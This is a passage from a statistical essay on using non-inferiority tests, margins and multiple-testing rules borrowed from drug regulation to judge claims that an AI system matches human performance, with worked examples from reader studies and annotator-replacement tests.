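*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared human readers with an AI trained to stand in for them when testing software for brain scans. The AI therefore had to be neither much worse nor much better than the readers. The task was to pick which of two images contained a pair of dots rather than a line. After a pilot study with three readers, the researchers calculated that they needed four readers and 640 pairs of images, and gave each reader a different 160 pairs. Each reader judged their pairs under four imaging conditions. The AI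 scored higher than the readers in all four, by between 0.3 and 6.5 points, and every 95% interval for the difference lay within the margin of 10 points either way. Two of the intervals reached 9.5 points, so a margin of 9 points would have changed the result.

Researchers outside medicine use similar statistical models. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compares people and language models on the grammar of invented words, and treats participants and items as crossed random factors.

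### Could the test have revealed a shortfall?

A study has *assay sensitivity* if it can detect a difference that exists. EMA considers this critical for non-inferiority trials, because a badly run trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This makes it harder for a company to show that a new drug is better, but easier to show that it is no worse. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

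Several faults can have this effect in an AI test. In the examples below, the true human accuracy is 80% and the AI should fail the test.

**Wrong answer keys.** Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 68%, 12 points below the humans'. If the key is wrong for a fifth of the four-option questions, correct answers to those questions are marked wrong and some wrong answers are marked right. The humans then score about 65% and the AI about 57%, and the gap shrinks to 8.8 points, which is inside the margin.

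**Careless participants.** If a fifth of participants click at random on the same kind of question, the human mean falls from 80% to 69%. An AI that scores 11 points below attentive people would then appear to match the human standard.

Saturated items, which everyone gets right, shrink the measured gap between AI and humans. If half the items are saturated, an AI that is 16 points worse on the other half is only 8 points worse overall. Yu and colleagues chose images that were neither too hard nor too easy for their readers, but difficulty still affected the result. With the standard software and the fastest scans, the gap between AI and readers was 8.7 points on the harder images, where readers averaged 83%, and 4.3 points on the easier ones, where they averaged 95%.

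**Unequal tools or time.** People who must answer from memory in two minutes may do much worse than they would at work. Radiologists in reader studies often see only the images, but in a clinic they would usually also have the patient's history and other test results.

Carelessness and unequal conditions are more dangerous in an AI test than in a drug trial. Poor conduct in a drug trial tends to affect both groups of patients, but inattention in an AI test lowers only the human score. It can therefore lead to a false claim that the AI is *better* than humans, as well as a false claim that it is no worse.

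The most direct check in medicine is to add a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo by roughly as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial can't be trusted to show that the new drug is no worse. An evaluator can do the same by adding an older AI model, or a group of less trained people, already known to be worse than the human reference. If the known shortfall doesn't show up, the subtask can't support a claim that the AI matches humans. The added model or group should be only moderately worse, say by 15 points, to show whether the test can detect shortfalls close to the margin. A model that guesses at random is a poor choice because it will fail almost any test. Each subtask needs its own check, since the answer key may be full of mistakes in one subtask even if it is sound in the others.

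When a trial can't include a placebo, the EMA expects companies to compare the established drug's results with its results in earlier trials, and to plan that comparison in advance. Evaluators can likewise check whether their human participants did about as well as similar people did in the past. They can also include a few items that any attentive person would get right, and have experts recheck the answer key wherever strong performers agree on an answer that differs from it.

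### Missing details in published human baselines

Readers can only judge these matters if evaluators report them, and most don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 include a human baseline. Of these, 47 give a numerical score, but just one states a time limit and just one states the screen resolution.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests.

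*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists much of what is missing. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. They should normally summarise human performance by the mean or by the same measure they use for the AI, and justify any other choice. The methods described here would also require developers to publish each person's score on each subtask, because an overall mean doesn't show how much people vary.

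### When there is no answer key

Some tasks have no answer key apart from human judgement, such as rating how supportive a message is. The AI's accuracy can't be measured directly, but an evaluator can ask whether it agrees with a group of people as well as its members agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a non-inferiority test. An annotator is a person who labels or rates items. The test has five steps:

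1. At least three annotators and the AI label a random sample of items. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.
2. The analyst sets one annotator aside and scores the AI's label for each item by the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. The excluded annotator's label gets a score in the same way.
3. The analyst calculates the share of items on which the AI's score is at least as high as the excluded annotator's, and the share on which the annotator's is at least as high as the AI's. Ties count towards both.
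4. A paired t-test checks whether the AI's share is less than a margin ε below the annotator's.
5. The analyst repeats this for every annotator and adjusts for the number of tests. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the AI does better than one annotator on 12 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 73. The AI does at least as well as the annotator on 85% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the AI on 88%. The AI's shortfall is therefore 3 points, with a standard error of 5.2. If ε is 15 points, the shortfall is 2.3 standard errors inside the margin, which is significant before the adjustment. If ε is 10 points, it is 1.3 standard errors inside, and the AI fails against this annotator.

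Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because an AI saves more money when it replaces more expensive people. The choice of ε largely decides the outcome, since nearly all the models in their data passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

They also advise testing each domain separately, and their results show that a model can do well in one and poorly in another. In ratings of the emotional support that AI models offered to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects. With images of skin lesions, the models did well on colour but poorly on shape.

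The test measures agreement with human annotators, not correctness. An AI does best by always giving the majority's answer, so one that is correct where most people are wrong will lose. Weak annotators who disagree with each other can also make the standard too easy to meet, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree.

Saturation is a problem here too. People rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small language model, passed this part of the test because its marks were similarly lopsided, although they barely correlated with people's marks on that dataset. The other models gave the top mark only about 30% of the time.

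Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*, apply a related idea to outlines drawn on medical scans. They compare the AI's disagreement with experts to the experts' disagreement with one another. Their null hypothesis is that the two are equal, so failing to find a difference proves little, as they acknowledge. In simulations with synthetic outlines, their method missed real disagreement 7% of the time on average, and the rate varied widely between settings. Each miss would become a false claim if failing to find a difference were taken to show that the AI matches the experts.

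*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the annotator test that does not require the same people to label every item, a condition that 11 of the 20 datasets in its evaluation did not meet. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the AI's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The AI passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. In simulations with a known correct answer, AIs that were worse than the humans passed less than 5% of the time. AIs that were better passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200.

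Omar and colleagues also tried an AI that labels at random, a useful check on assay sensitivity. It never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but began to pass below that. They therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. On a set of photographs with known labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

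Neither annotator test fully accounts for noise from the annotators. Calderon and colleagues' t-tests account for the choice of items but treat the annotators as fixed. Omar and colleagues resample labels without tracking who gave them. This matters little when hundreds of people label a few items each, but when the same three people label everything, passing shows that the AI could stand in for one of those three and is much weaker evidence that it could stand in for others in their profession.

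## How large a shortfall can still count as a match?

With a margin of zero, an AI has to prove that it is better than humans. An AI exactly as good as humans then passes a subtask only 5% of the time, however many items the subtask has. Its chance of passing all ten subtasks is about one in ten trillion.

A very wide margin makes the claim meaningless. With a margin of 30 points and 200 answers each, an AI that scores 60% against the humans' 80% passes, although it makes twice as many mistakes. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a random guesser would count as a match for humans who score 80% under any margin above 55 points.

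An evaluator can borrow a margin from drug regulation, derive one from the harm that errors cause, or base one on how much people's performance varies. All three methods take judgement and can produce a margin that is far too generous.

### Margins from drug regulation

Drug regulators start from how well the established drug works. The FDA uses M₁ for the drug's whole effect compared with a placebo. A new drug that fell short by more than M₁ would be worse than no treatment. M₂ is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, which can't exceed M₁ and is usually much smaller.

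The FDA followed this procedure for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the established drug, streptokinase, had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 2.1. The FDA cautiously used that lower bound as M₁. It then required a new drug to keep at least half of the benefit, which made M₂ 1.05 points. A trial showed that the death rate with reteplase was, at most, less than 1.05 points above streptokinase's, and the FDA approved it.

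In an AI test, humans take the place of the established drug and guessing takes the place of the placebo. Suppose people have got 40 of 50 four-option questions right. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The lower end of the 95% interval for human accuracy is 80 − 1.96 × 5.7, or 68.9%.
2. Guessing scores 25%, so M₁ is 43.9 points, or about 44.
3. If the AI must preserve half of the human advantage over guessing, M₂ is 22 points. If it must preserve 80%, M₂ is 8.8 points.

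The running example's margin of 10 points preserves about 77% of M₁.

One weakness of this method is that M₁ depends on things that have little to do with whether the AI matches humans. With 500 human answers instead of 50, M₁ rises to 51.5 points, and preserving 80% of it allows a shortfall of 10.3 points. If the evaluator makes the questions open-ended so that nobody can guess the answers, and people still score 80% on 50 of them, M₁ rises to 69 points, and preserving half of it allows a shortfall of 34 points.

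The fraction to preserve is also a matter of opinion. FDA usually asks makers of heart drugs to show that the drug keeps half of the effect, partly because trials that could show more would be impractically large. In antibiotic trials, M₂ is commonly 10 to 15 percentage points. Drug companies complained that FDA's 2010 draft guidance defined M₂ vaguely and subjectively. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version gave no new definition.

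EMA is stricter about margins chosen for practical reasons. If no trial of a feasible size can rule out a difference that matters, it wants the company to say so rather than choose a wider margin that the trial can achieve. The same should apply to AI tests. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of items needed, but test items are usually much easier to obtain than patients.

### Fixed margin or synthesis?

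Regulators have two ways of combining the earlier evidence with the new trial. The *fixed-margin method*, used above, turns the earlier evidence into a single number before the new trial starts. The *synthesis method* sets only the fraction to preserve and accounts for the noise from both studies in one calculation.

Let d be the AI's score minus the humans' in the new study, and H the humans' lead over guessing in the earlier one. Their standard errors are SE_N and SE_H, and f is the fraction to preserve. Under the fixed-margin method, the AI passes if

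d − 1.96 × SE_N > −(1 − f) × (H − 1.96 × SE_H).

Under the synthesis method, it passes if

d + (1 − f) × H − 1.96 × √(SE_N² + (1 − f)² × SE_H²) > 0.

Suppose the AI gets 36 of 50 questions right in the new study, and people again get 40 of 50. Then d is −8 points and SE_N is 8.5, while H is 55 and SE_H is 5.7. With f at one half, the lower bound in the fixed-margin method is −24.7, which is below the margin of −22, so the AI fails. In the synthesis method, the lower bound is +1.9, which is above zero, so the AI passes on the same data.

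The fixed-margin method is stricter because it assumes bad luck in both studies at once. In effect, it adds the two standard errors, whereas the synthesis method adds their squares and takes the square root. In the EMA's worked example, the combined standard error for the new drug's advantage over a placebo is 4.59 with the fixed-margin method and 3.42 with the synthesis method.

FDA recommends the fixed margin method for showing that a drug works at all, and accepts the synthesis method for showing that it keeps enough of the old drug's effect. EMA points out that synthesis never produces a margin in the units of the outcome, so nobody can judge whether the permitted loss is acceptable. This is a good reason to use a fixed margin for AI claims, since readers can judge a shortfall of 10 points more easily than a preserved fraction of 77%.

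Both methods assume that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did before. In an AI test, this means people must still beat guessing by as much as they did in the earlier study. If the new questions are so hard that people score only 45%, they are 20 points above guessing, and a random guesser would count as a match under a 22-point margin.

### Beating chance is not matching humans

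The EMA distinguishes two aims of a non-inferiority trial. A trial of *absolute efficacy* is meant to show that the new drug is better than a placebo, even if it is less effective than the established drug. A trial of *relative efficacy* is meant to show that the new drug is not worse than the established one by more than a clinically acceptable amount.

The 22-point margin serves the first aim. An AI with a true accuracy of 58% is far better than a guesser, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes as people who score 80%, so few readers would say it matches them. The EMA warns against justifying a margin for relative efficacy simply as a fraction of the old drug's effect. If the old drug works very well, losing half its effect may be serious. The FDA likewise says a large effect may call for preserving a larger fraction of it.

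An evaluator who only wants to show that an AI beats guessing doesn't need M₁. Drug companies use it to compare a new drug with a placebo indirectly, because withholding treatment from seriously ill patients would be unethical. The accuracy of guessing is known, so the evaluator can compare the AI with it directly. If an AI gets 20 of 50 four-option questions right, the lower confidence bound on its accuracy is 28.6%, which is above the 25% expected from guessing. M₁ still sets a ceiling on the margin, since a larger one can't support any claim.

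The European rules could still change. The consultation on EMA's draft guideline closed on 31 May 2026, and the agency still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

### Margins from the consequences of errors

For relative efficacy, the EMA wants companies to relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients. An evaluator can similarly work out the consequences of the extra errors. A shortfall of 10 percentage points means 1,000 extra errors in every 10,000 items.

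Imagine a hospital that wants an AI for two subtasks, filing letters and checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations. Each misfiled letter costs a clerk five minutes, so 1,000 extra errors cost about 83 hours of work. If one prescription error in 100 leads to a serious injury, 1,000 extra errors cause ten injuries. Suppose the hospital would tolerate at most 100 extra hours and one extra injury per 10,000 items. The margins are then

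100 hours ÷ (10,000 items × 1/12 hour) = 12 points for letters

1 injury ÷ (10,000 items × 0.01 injuries) = 1 point for prescriptions.

A claim about every subtask can therefore use a different margin for each. FDA also asks for a stricter M₂ when treatment failure is irreversible. The evaluator should justify each margin separately before seeing the AI's scores. Otherwise, the AI's weakest subtask might get the widest margin. It may also help to split a subtask by type of error, because accuracy counts a missed drug interaction and a false alarm equally, even though the first is usually much worse.

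Evaluators rarely know how much harm an error does or how much harm is acceptable. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, consider asking doctors or patients how much effectiveness they would give up in return for other benefits, but expect this to have limited success with regulators, who may want data to justify the margin.

Regulators also disagree about whether a product's other advantages should widen the margin. FDA allows a larger M₂ for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. EMA does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin. It prefers that the company show the drug works and then demonstrate the advantage separately.

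EMA's approach is better for capability claims. A firm may be right to use an AI that costs a hundredth as much as its staff and is 15 points less accurate, but the low cost doesn't make the AI as accurate as the staff. Calderon and colleagues' larger ε for experts, who cost more to replace, has the same problem. An AI that passes with it may be worth using without matching the experts.

A margin based on consequences also fails if the score doesn't measure what matters. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators score Korean translations of English documents. Some documents came from a single translation system, and others mixed passages from several systems, which made their style and terminology inconsistent. The scores passed as equivalent within a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the inconsistent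 documents even scored slightly higher. But when raters saw matched passages side by side, they picked the consistent one in 87.3% of trials. The translators had scored each passage separately, on a form with nowhere to record inconsistency between passages, so a smaller margin wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Should human variation widen the margin?

Some drugs reach quite different levels in the same person from one dose to the next. The European bioequivalence guideline of 2010 allowed wider limits for the peak concentration of such *highly variable* drugs. If s is the standard deviation between doses of the original drug in the same person, on a logarithmic scale, the limits are

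exp(−0.760 × s) and exp(+0.760 × s).

The limits start to widen when the variation passes 30%, where the formula gives the usual 80% and 125%, and stop widening at 50%, where they are 69.84% and 143.19%. The reasoning is that patients who take the original drug already experience these swings, so a somewhat larger average difference shouldn't harm them. The company must show that the variation is real by giving people the original more than once, and must argue that the wider limits are clinically harmless. The estimated ratio must also stay between 80% and 125%.

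The drug rule uses variation within one person, so it doesn't justify calling an AI's shortfall harmless because it is smaller than the differences between people. Those differences also tend to cancel out across a workforce. Suppose a department's staff have accuracies between 72% and 88%, with an average of 80%. An AI with 72% accuracy matches the weakest member, but if it replaces everyone, the department makes 40% more mistakes.

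Bad human data also makes a margin based on human variation easier to meet. Suppose the margin is one standard deviation of people's accuracy, which is 8 points in the previous section's example. The AI then needs a true accuracy above 72%. If a fifth of the participants answer carelessly, as in that section, the mean falls to 69% and the standard deviation rises to about 23 points, so the AI only needs a true accuracy above about 46%.

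He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, used a margin of this kind to test whether GPT-4o mini, a small language model, could replace one member of a group of annotators without changing how well the group agreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The margin was the difference in alpha between two groups of people, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. As a check, they also replaced the annotator's labels with random ones.

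| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Agreement with one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Agreement with one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

People agreed less about the political statements, and the margin there was wider. Random labels failed both tests, but they came much closer to passing on the political statements, where they lowered agreement by only 0.008. They even came closer than the model did, although the model hardly changed agreement.

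Group size is another possible explanation, besides low agreement. The groups had 43 people for the political statements and 19 for the films, and He and colleagues show that one replacement matters less in a larger group. The margin was also very unstable. For the political statements, it averaged 0.034 over ten repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.030, so it must sometimes have been close to zero. A difference between two groups of people is partly sampling noise, which is larger in small samples, so a study with fewer items will tend to have a wider margin. This gives evaluators a reason to collect less data.

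Human variation is more useful for checking a margin that the evaluator has chosen for other reasons. If doctors average 80% on a subtask and medical students average 72%, a 10-point margin would let an AI no better than the average student pass as a match for doctors. The margin would need to be well below 8 points to support a claim of matching doctors.

### Percentage points, ratios or odds

A fixed margin in percentage points allows proportionally more errors as human accuracy approaches 100%. If people score 80%, an AI that just meets a 10-point margin makes 1.5 times as many errors as they do. If people score 95%, it makes three times as many, and if they score 99%, eleven times as many.

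The evaluator can instead limit the *error ratio*, which is the AI's error rate divided by the humans', or the *odds ratio*, which is the AI's odds of a correct answer divided by the humans'. The odds are the accuracy divided by the error rate, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4. The table shows the accuracy at which an AI stops counting as a match under each rule. All three rules give the same threshold when humans score 80%.

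| Human accuracy | 10-point difference | Error ratio of 1.5 | Odds ratio of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 37% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| 95% | 85% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| 99% | 89% | 98.5% | 98.3% |

The error ratio works well at high accuracies but badly at low ones. If people score 50% on four-option questions, it sets the limit at the level of guessing. The odds ratio gives sensible limits throughout the table, but few readers have an intuition for odds. A ratio of accuracies, such as 70/80, is a poor choice near 100%, because if people score 99%, it lets the AI's accuracy fall to just under 87%.

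The scale can also change the verdict on the same data. Suppose the AI and the humans each get 190 of 200 items right. The lower bound on the difference is −3.6 points, which passes easily with a 10-point margin. For the error ratio R, the analyst calculates the upper bound on a logarithmic scale:

ln R + 1.645 × √(â/(n(1 − â)) + ĥ/(m(1 − ĥ))).

When the AI and the humans each make ten errors, R is 1 and its upper bound is 2.05, so the AI fails the test if the limit is 1.5. Ten errors each are too few to rule out that the AI makes twice as many errors as people.

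For heart attack drugs, FDA switched from margins in percentage points to margins expressed as ratios. Deaths were falling as general care improved, so the established drug's benefit in percentage points was likely to shrink, and a margin based on old trials would have become too wide. The relative reduction in deaths seemed more stable. For tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug, FDA allowed a death rate at most 1.14 times that of the established drug. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104, and FDA approved the drug.

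Evaluators often don't know in advance how well people will do on a new subtask, so they can require the AI to pass both the 10-point test and the error-ratio test. The 10-point test is stricter when human accuracy is below 80%, and the error-ratio test is stricter when it is higher. Each test can use the full 5% significance level because the AI has to pass both.

### Losses that add up from one model to the next

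Human answers are expensive, so a developer may compare a new model with its predecessor instead of with people. If the first model is less than 10 points worse than humans, and the second is less than 10 points worse than the first, the second could be almost 20 points worse than humans. A third model, held to the same limit against the second, could be almost 30 points worse than humans.

In drug trials this is called *biocreep*. Schumi and Wittes imagine that drug A clearly beats a placebo, drug B is non-inferior to A, and drug C is non-inferior to B. If the margins were too wide, C might be less effective than a placebo.

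The losses can accumulate even when every test is large and properly run. Suppose people score 80%, and three successive models have true accuracies of 76%, 72% and 68%. The first model is compared with people, and each later model with the one before it. With 1,000 fresh answers from each side in every comparison, each model passes its test more than 90% of the time. All three pass about 78% of the time, although the third is 12 points worse than humans. New models usually improve overall, so a steady decline is most likely on a neglected subtask or in a series of increasingly cheap versions.

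The best remedy is to keep comparing every model with people. If new human data are unavailable, the analyst can add up the differences and combine their standard errors, much as in the synthesis method. Suppose the first model scores 4 points below people and the second 4 points below the first, with standard errors of 1.9 and 2.0 points. Each comparison has a lower bound of about −7, so both pass. But the total difference is −8 points, with a standard error of 2.7 and a lower bound of −12.4, so the second model has not been shown to match humans.

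### Setting the margin in advance

A margin chosen to fit the scores can always produce a pass, and even limited freedom to change it raises the false claim rate. Suppose the AI and the humans each give 200 answers, and the AI's true accuracy is exactly 10 points below the humans'. With a 10-point margin, the AI passes 5% of the time. If the evaluator stretches the margin to 15 points whenever the AI fails, the pass rate rises to about 31%. EMA strongly discourages choosing or changing the margin afterwards, even for honest reasons, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data played no part.

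A margin can depend on a trial's results even when the rule for setting it is written in advance. In the 1990s, FDA set the margin in antibiotic trials according to the cure rate of whichever drug did better in the trial. The margin was 15 points if that rate was 80–89% and 20 points if it was 70–79%, so the new drug could face an easier test if both drugs did slightly worse than expected. Evaluators should therefore publish the margin for each subtask, with its scale and the reasons for it, before they score the AI.

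Readers may dispute even a margin fixed in advance, so a good report also shows how the conclusion depends on it. Readers can then compare each subtask's lower bound with a stricter margin. A claim about every subtask depends on whether the lowest of these bounds meets that margin.

Suppose humans score 80% on each of ten subtasks, the AI scores 84, 83, 82, 81, 80, 80, 79, 78, 76 and 75%, and each score is based on 400 answers.

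| Margin | Subtasks passed | Match on every subtask? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 | no |
| 5 points | 6 | no |
| 8 points | 8 | no |
| 9 points | 9 | no |
| 10 points | 10 | yes |
| 15 points | 10 | yes |

The lowest of the lower bounds is −9.8 points, so the claim only just passes with the planned margin of 10. A reader who would accept a shortfall of at most 8 points can see that the AI falls short of that standard on two subtasks. Readers can check other studies in the same way when the intervals are published. In Kim and colleagues' translation study, the 90% interval for the difference in scores ran from −2.05 to +0.04 points, so the result passes with their margin of 3 points but would have failed with a margin of 2.

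The verdict should rest on the margin fixed in advance, with the other rows as additional information. An evaluator who also wants to make formal claims at stricter margins should plan those tests beforehand and control their combined error rate, as EMA advises.

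## Does testing many subtasks call for a correction?

The more statistical tests an analyst runs, the greater the chance that at least one produces a false claim. Suppose an AI falls short of humans by exactly the margin on all ten subtasks of the running example. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The best-known remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the error rate by the number of tests, so the analyst would test each subtask at 0.5%.

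Whether the analyst needs a correction depends on the claim. The table gives the rule for four claims about ten subtasks, where each p-value comes from the non-inferiority test on one subtask.

| Claim: the AI matches humans on… | The claim is false if… | Rule that keeps false claims to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| every subtask | the AI fails at least one | every p-value is at most 5% |
| at least one subtask | the AI fails all ten | the smallest p-value is at most 0.5% |
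| these named subtasks | the AI fails any of those named | Holm's method |
| at least r subtasks | the AI matches on fewer than r | the r-th smallest p-value is at most 5%/(11 − r) |

### Every subtask

A claim about every subtask needs no correction. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the claim is false. Then the AI falls short by the margin or more on at least one subtask. Call it subtask j.
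2. The analyst makes the claim only if all ten tests pass, including the test on subtask j.
3. A false claim therefore requires the test on subtask j to err, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In symbols,

P(all ten tests pass) ≤ P(test j passes) ≤ 0.05.

The proof works for any number of subtasks, and the tests don't have to be independent. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, because the null hypothesis is the union of the separate null hypotheses ("the AI fails subtask 1, or subtask 2, or…") and the analyst rejects it only when every separate test rejects (the intersection). Roger Berger published a proof in 1982. He restates the result in Berger and Senn, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, to explain why a bioequivalence trial can run both of Schuirmann's one-sided tests at 5%.

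A generic drug can't deliver both too much and too little, but an AI can fail several subtasks at once. Deborah Mayo, who hosted the exchange on her blog, wondered whether this mattered, using the example of a job candidate who must be good at both philosophy and statistics but might be bad at both. She concluded that the 5% limit still holds. The proof confirms this because it requires only one failed subtask. Further failures make a false claim less likely. An AI exactly at the margin on one subtask and far above it on the other nine passes all ten tests about 5% of the time. If it is at the margin on two subtasks instead of one, and the tests are independent, it passes about 0.25% of the time.

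Drug regulators apply the same rule. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) uses the term *co-primary endpoints* for outcomes that a drug must all improve. For example, a migraine drug may have to relieve both the headache and whichever other symptom bothers the patient most, and a combination vaccine has to work against each of its target pathogens. FDA requires no correction in such trials because a drug succeeds only if it improves every endpoint. But it warns that each extra endpoint makes it easier to miss a drug that works. The next section calculates this effect for AI tests.

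Machine-learning researchers have begun to make claims of this kind too. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) train image generators with an outside judge that scores only one in 32 generated samples. They report that the results are "jointly non-inferior" to those from a judge that scores every sample, in four comparisons covering two models and two benchmarks. Because the joint claim requires non-inferiority in all four comparisons, each can be tested at the full error rate.

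Applying a Bonferroni correction anyway would not cause more false claims, but passing would take far more data. If the AI and the humans both score 80% on a subtask, passing takes 87 answers from each at the 5% rate and 213 from each at the corrected rate of 0.5%.

### A bound for the worst subtask

The same reasoning gives a lower bound for the subtask on which the AI is truly worst. Let d be the true difference, AI minus human, on that subtask, and let L be the lower bound that the analyst calculates for it. L exceeds d at most 5% of the time. The lowest of the ten lower bounds can't be higher than L, so

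P(lowest bound > d) ≤ P(L > d) ≤ 0.05.

The lowest bound is therefore a valid 95% lower bound for the worst subtask, even though the analyst doesn't know which subtask that is. In the previous section's example with 400 answers per score, the lowest of the ten bounds was −9.8 points, so the analyst can report with 95% confidence that the AI is no more than 9.8 points below humans on any subtask.

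That confidence doesn't extend to all ten bounds at once. If the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten bounds is above the true difference for its subtask. A reader who wants the same confidence in all ten bounds together needs wider intervals, with a multiplier of 2.576 instead of 1.645.

The lowest bound also tends to be pessimistic. Suppose an AI has the same true accuracy as humans on all ten subtasks, with 400 answers each. Each subtask's lower bound averages about −4.7 points, but the lowest of the ten averages about −9.0, because it usually comes from the subtask where random error hurt the AI most.

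### Is the rule too strict?

If an AI is exactly at the margin on all ten subtasks and the tests are independent, it passes all ten with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. This is far below the 5% risk the analyst was willing to accept, so it may seem that each test could be much more lenient.

Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) make this argument to the FDA in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*. They consider a drug that must improve two outcomes to pass but improves neither. If the tests are independent and each has a 2.5% error rate, the drug passes both only 0.0625% of the time. Testing each outcome at √0.025, or 15.8%, would raise the overall error rate to 2.5% and make it much easier for a good drug to pass.

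But if the drug truly improves one of the outcomes, it passes that test almost every time, so the overall false claim rate rises to the error rate of the other test, which is now 15.8%. With ten subtasks and an overall target of 5%, the same calculation would allow an error rate of 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, on each one. An AI that got 33 of 50 items right where humans got 40 would pass that subtask, even though its observed shortfall of 14 points exceeds the 10-point margin.

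| True state of the AI | Overall false claim rate, each test at 5% | Overall false claim rate, each test at 74% |
|---|---|---|
| At the margin on all ten subtasks | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| At the margin on five, far above it on five | 0.00003% | 22% |
| At the margin on one, far above it on nine | 5% | 74% |

Niehaus and colleagues acknowledge that the 15.8% figure would not suit every situation, and write that analysts can calculate the right adjustment for each case from how strongly the tests depend on each other. The main problem is that when the AI is sure to pass nine tests, the outcome depends only on the tenth, however the tests are related. A more lenient rate is safe only if the analyst can already rule out an AI that is strong on some subtasks and weak on others, which is what a claim about every subtask is meant to do.

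Some drug developers had asked for much less, such as testing each co-primary endpoint at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA calls this "not acceptable" because it would weaken the evidence on outcomes that are each critical. Niehaus and colleagues agree that the 5% limit is right when the goal is assurance about each outcome.

### More powerful tests

Statisticians have found tests that pass more often than the ordinary rule and still keep the false claim rate to 5% in every case, including an AI with a single weakness. Berger (1988), in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means*, gives a simple one. For two subtasks with independent results, it works as follows:

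1. Calculate the usual statistic z for each subtask.
2. Divide the upper half of the bell curve into ten slices that each contain 5% of the probability. The top slice is everything above 1.645, the next runs from 1.282 to 1.645, and the lowest runs from 0 to 0.126.
3. Declare a match on both subtasks if the two statistics fall in the same slice.

The ordinary rule accepts only the top slice. Adding the other nine doesn't raise the maximum false claim rate, because if the AI is exactly at the margin on one subtask, its z there has a 5% chance of landing in any given slice, including the one that contains the other z.

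An AI at the margin on both subtasks passes this test 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.25% under the ordinary rule. An AI that is as good as humans on both, with 50 answers each, passes about 16% of the time instead of 12%. With ten subtasks the gain almost disappears, because ten statistics almost never fall in the same lower slice.

The test also gives some absurd results, such as failing an AI that would have passed with a lower score. Suppose humans get 80 of 100 items right on both subtasks and the AI gets 71 on both. Both statistics are about 0.17, so the AI passes. If the AI got 80 on one subtask and 71 on the other, the statistics would be 1.77 and 0.17, and it would fail.

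Berger describes a second, even more powerful test, which also accepts some slices below zero. With this test, an evaluator could declare that an AI system matches humans even when its observed shortfall exceeds the margin on every subtask. Berger calls the test "rather counterintuitive" and suggests that such tests may be mainly of theoretical interest.

Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, reject the whole approach. They object that tests designed to beat the traditional ones draw conclusions from data that are almost pure noise. Each new test, they argue, counts more results as successes, stopping only where the maximum false claim rate would exceed 5%. This raises the chance of passing for good and bad products alike. They think a test should measure how strongly the data support the claim, and a result right next to the null hypothesis can't support it strongly.

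They allow only that someone who was sure beforehand that the truth did not lie near the margin on both subtasks might reasonably accept such results, and they doubt that many practitioners hold that view. They also admit that they recently proposed a test of this kind.

Berger replied in 2014 that this criticism rests on intuition and that the theory is sound. He and Jason Hsu had acknowledged that their bioequivalence tests were counterintuitive and suggested changes that removed the strange results while keeping some of the extra power.

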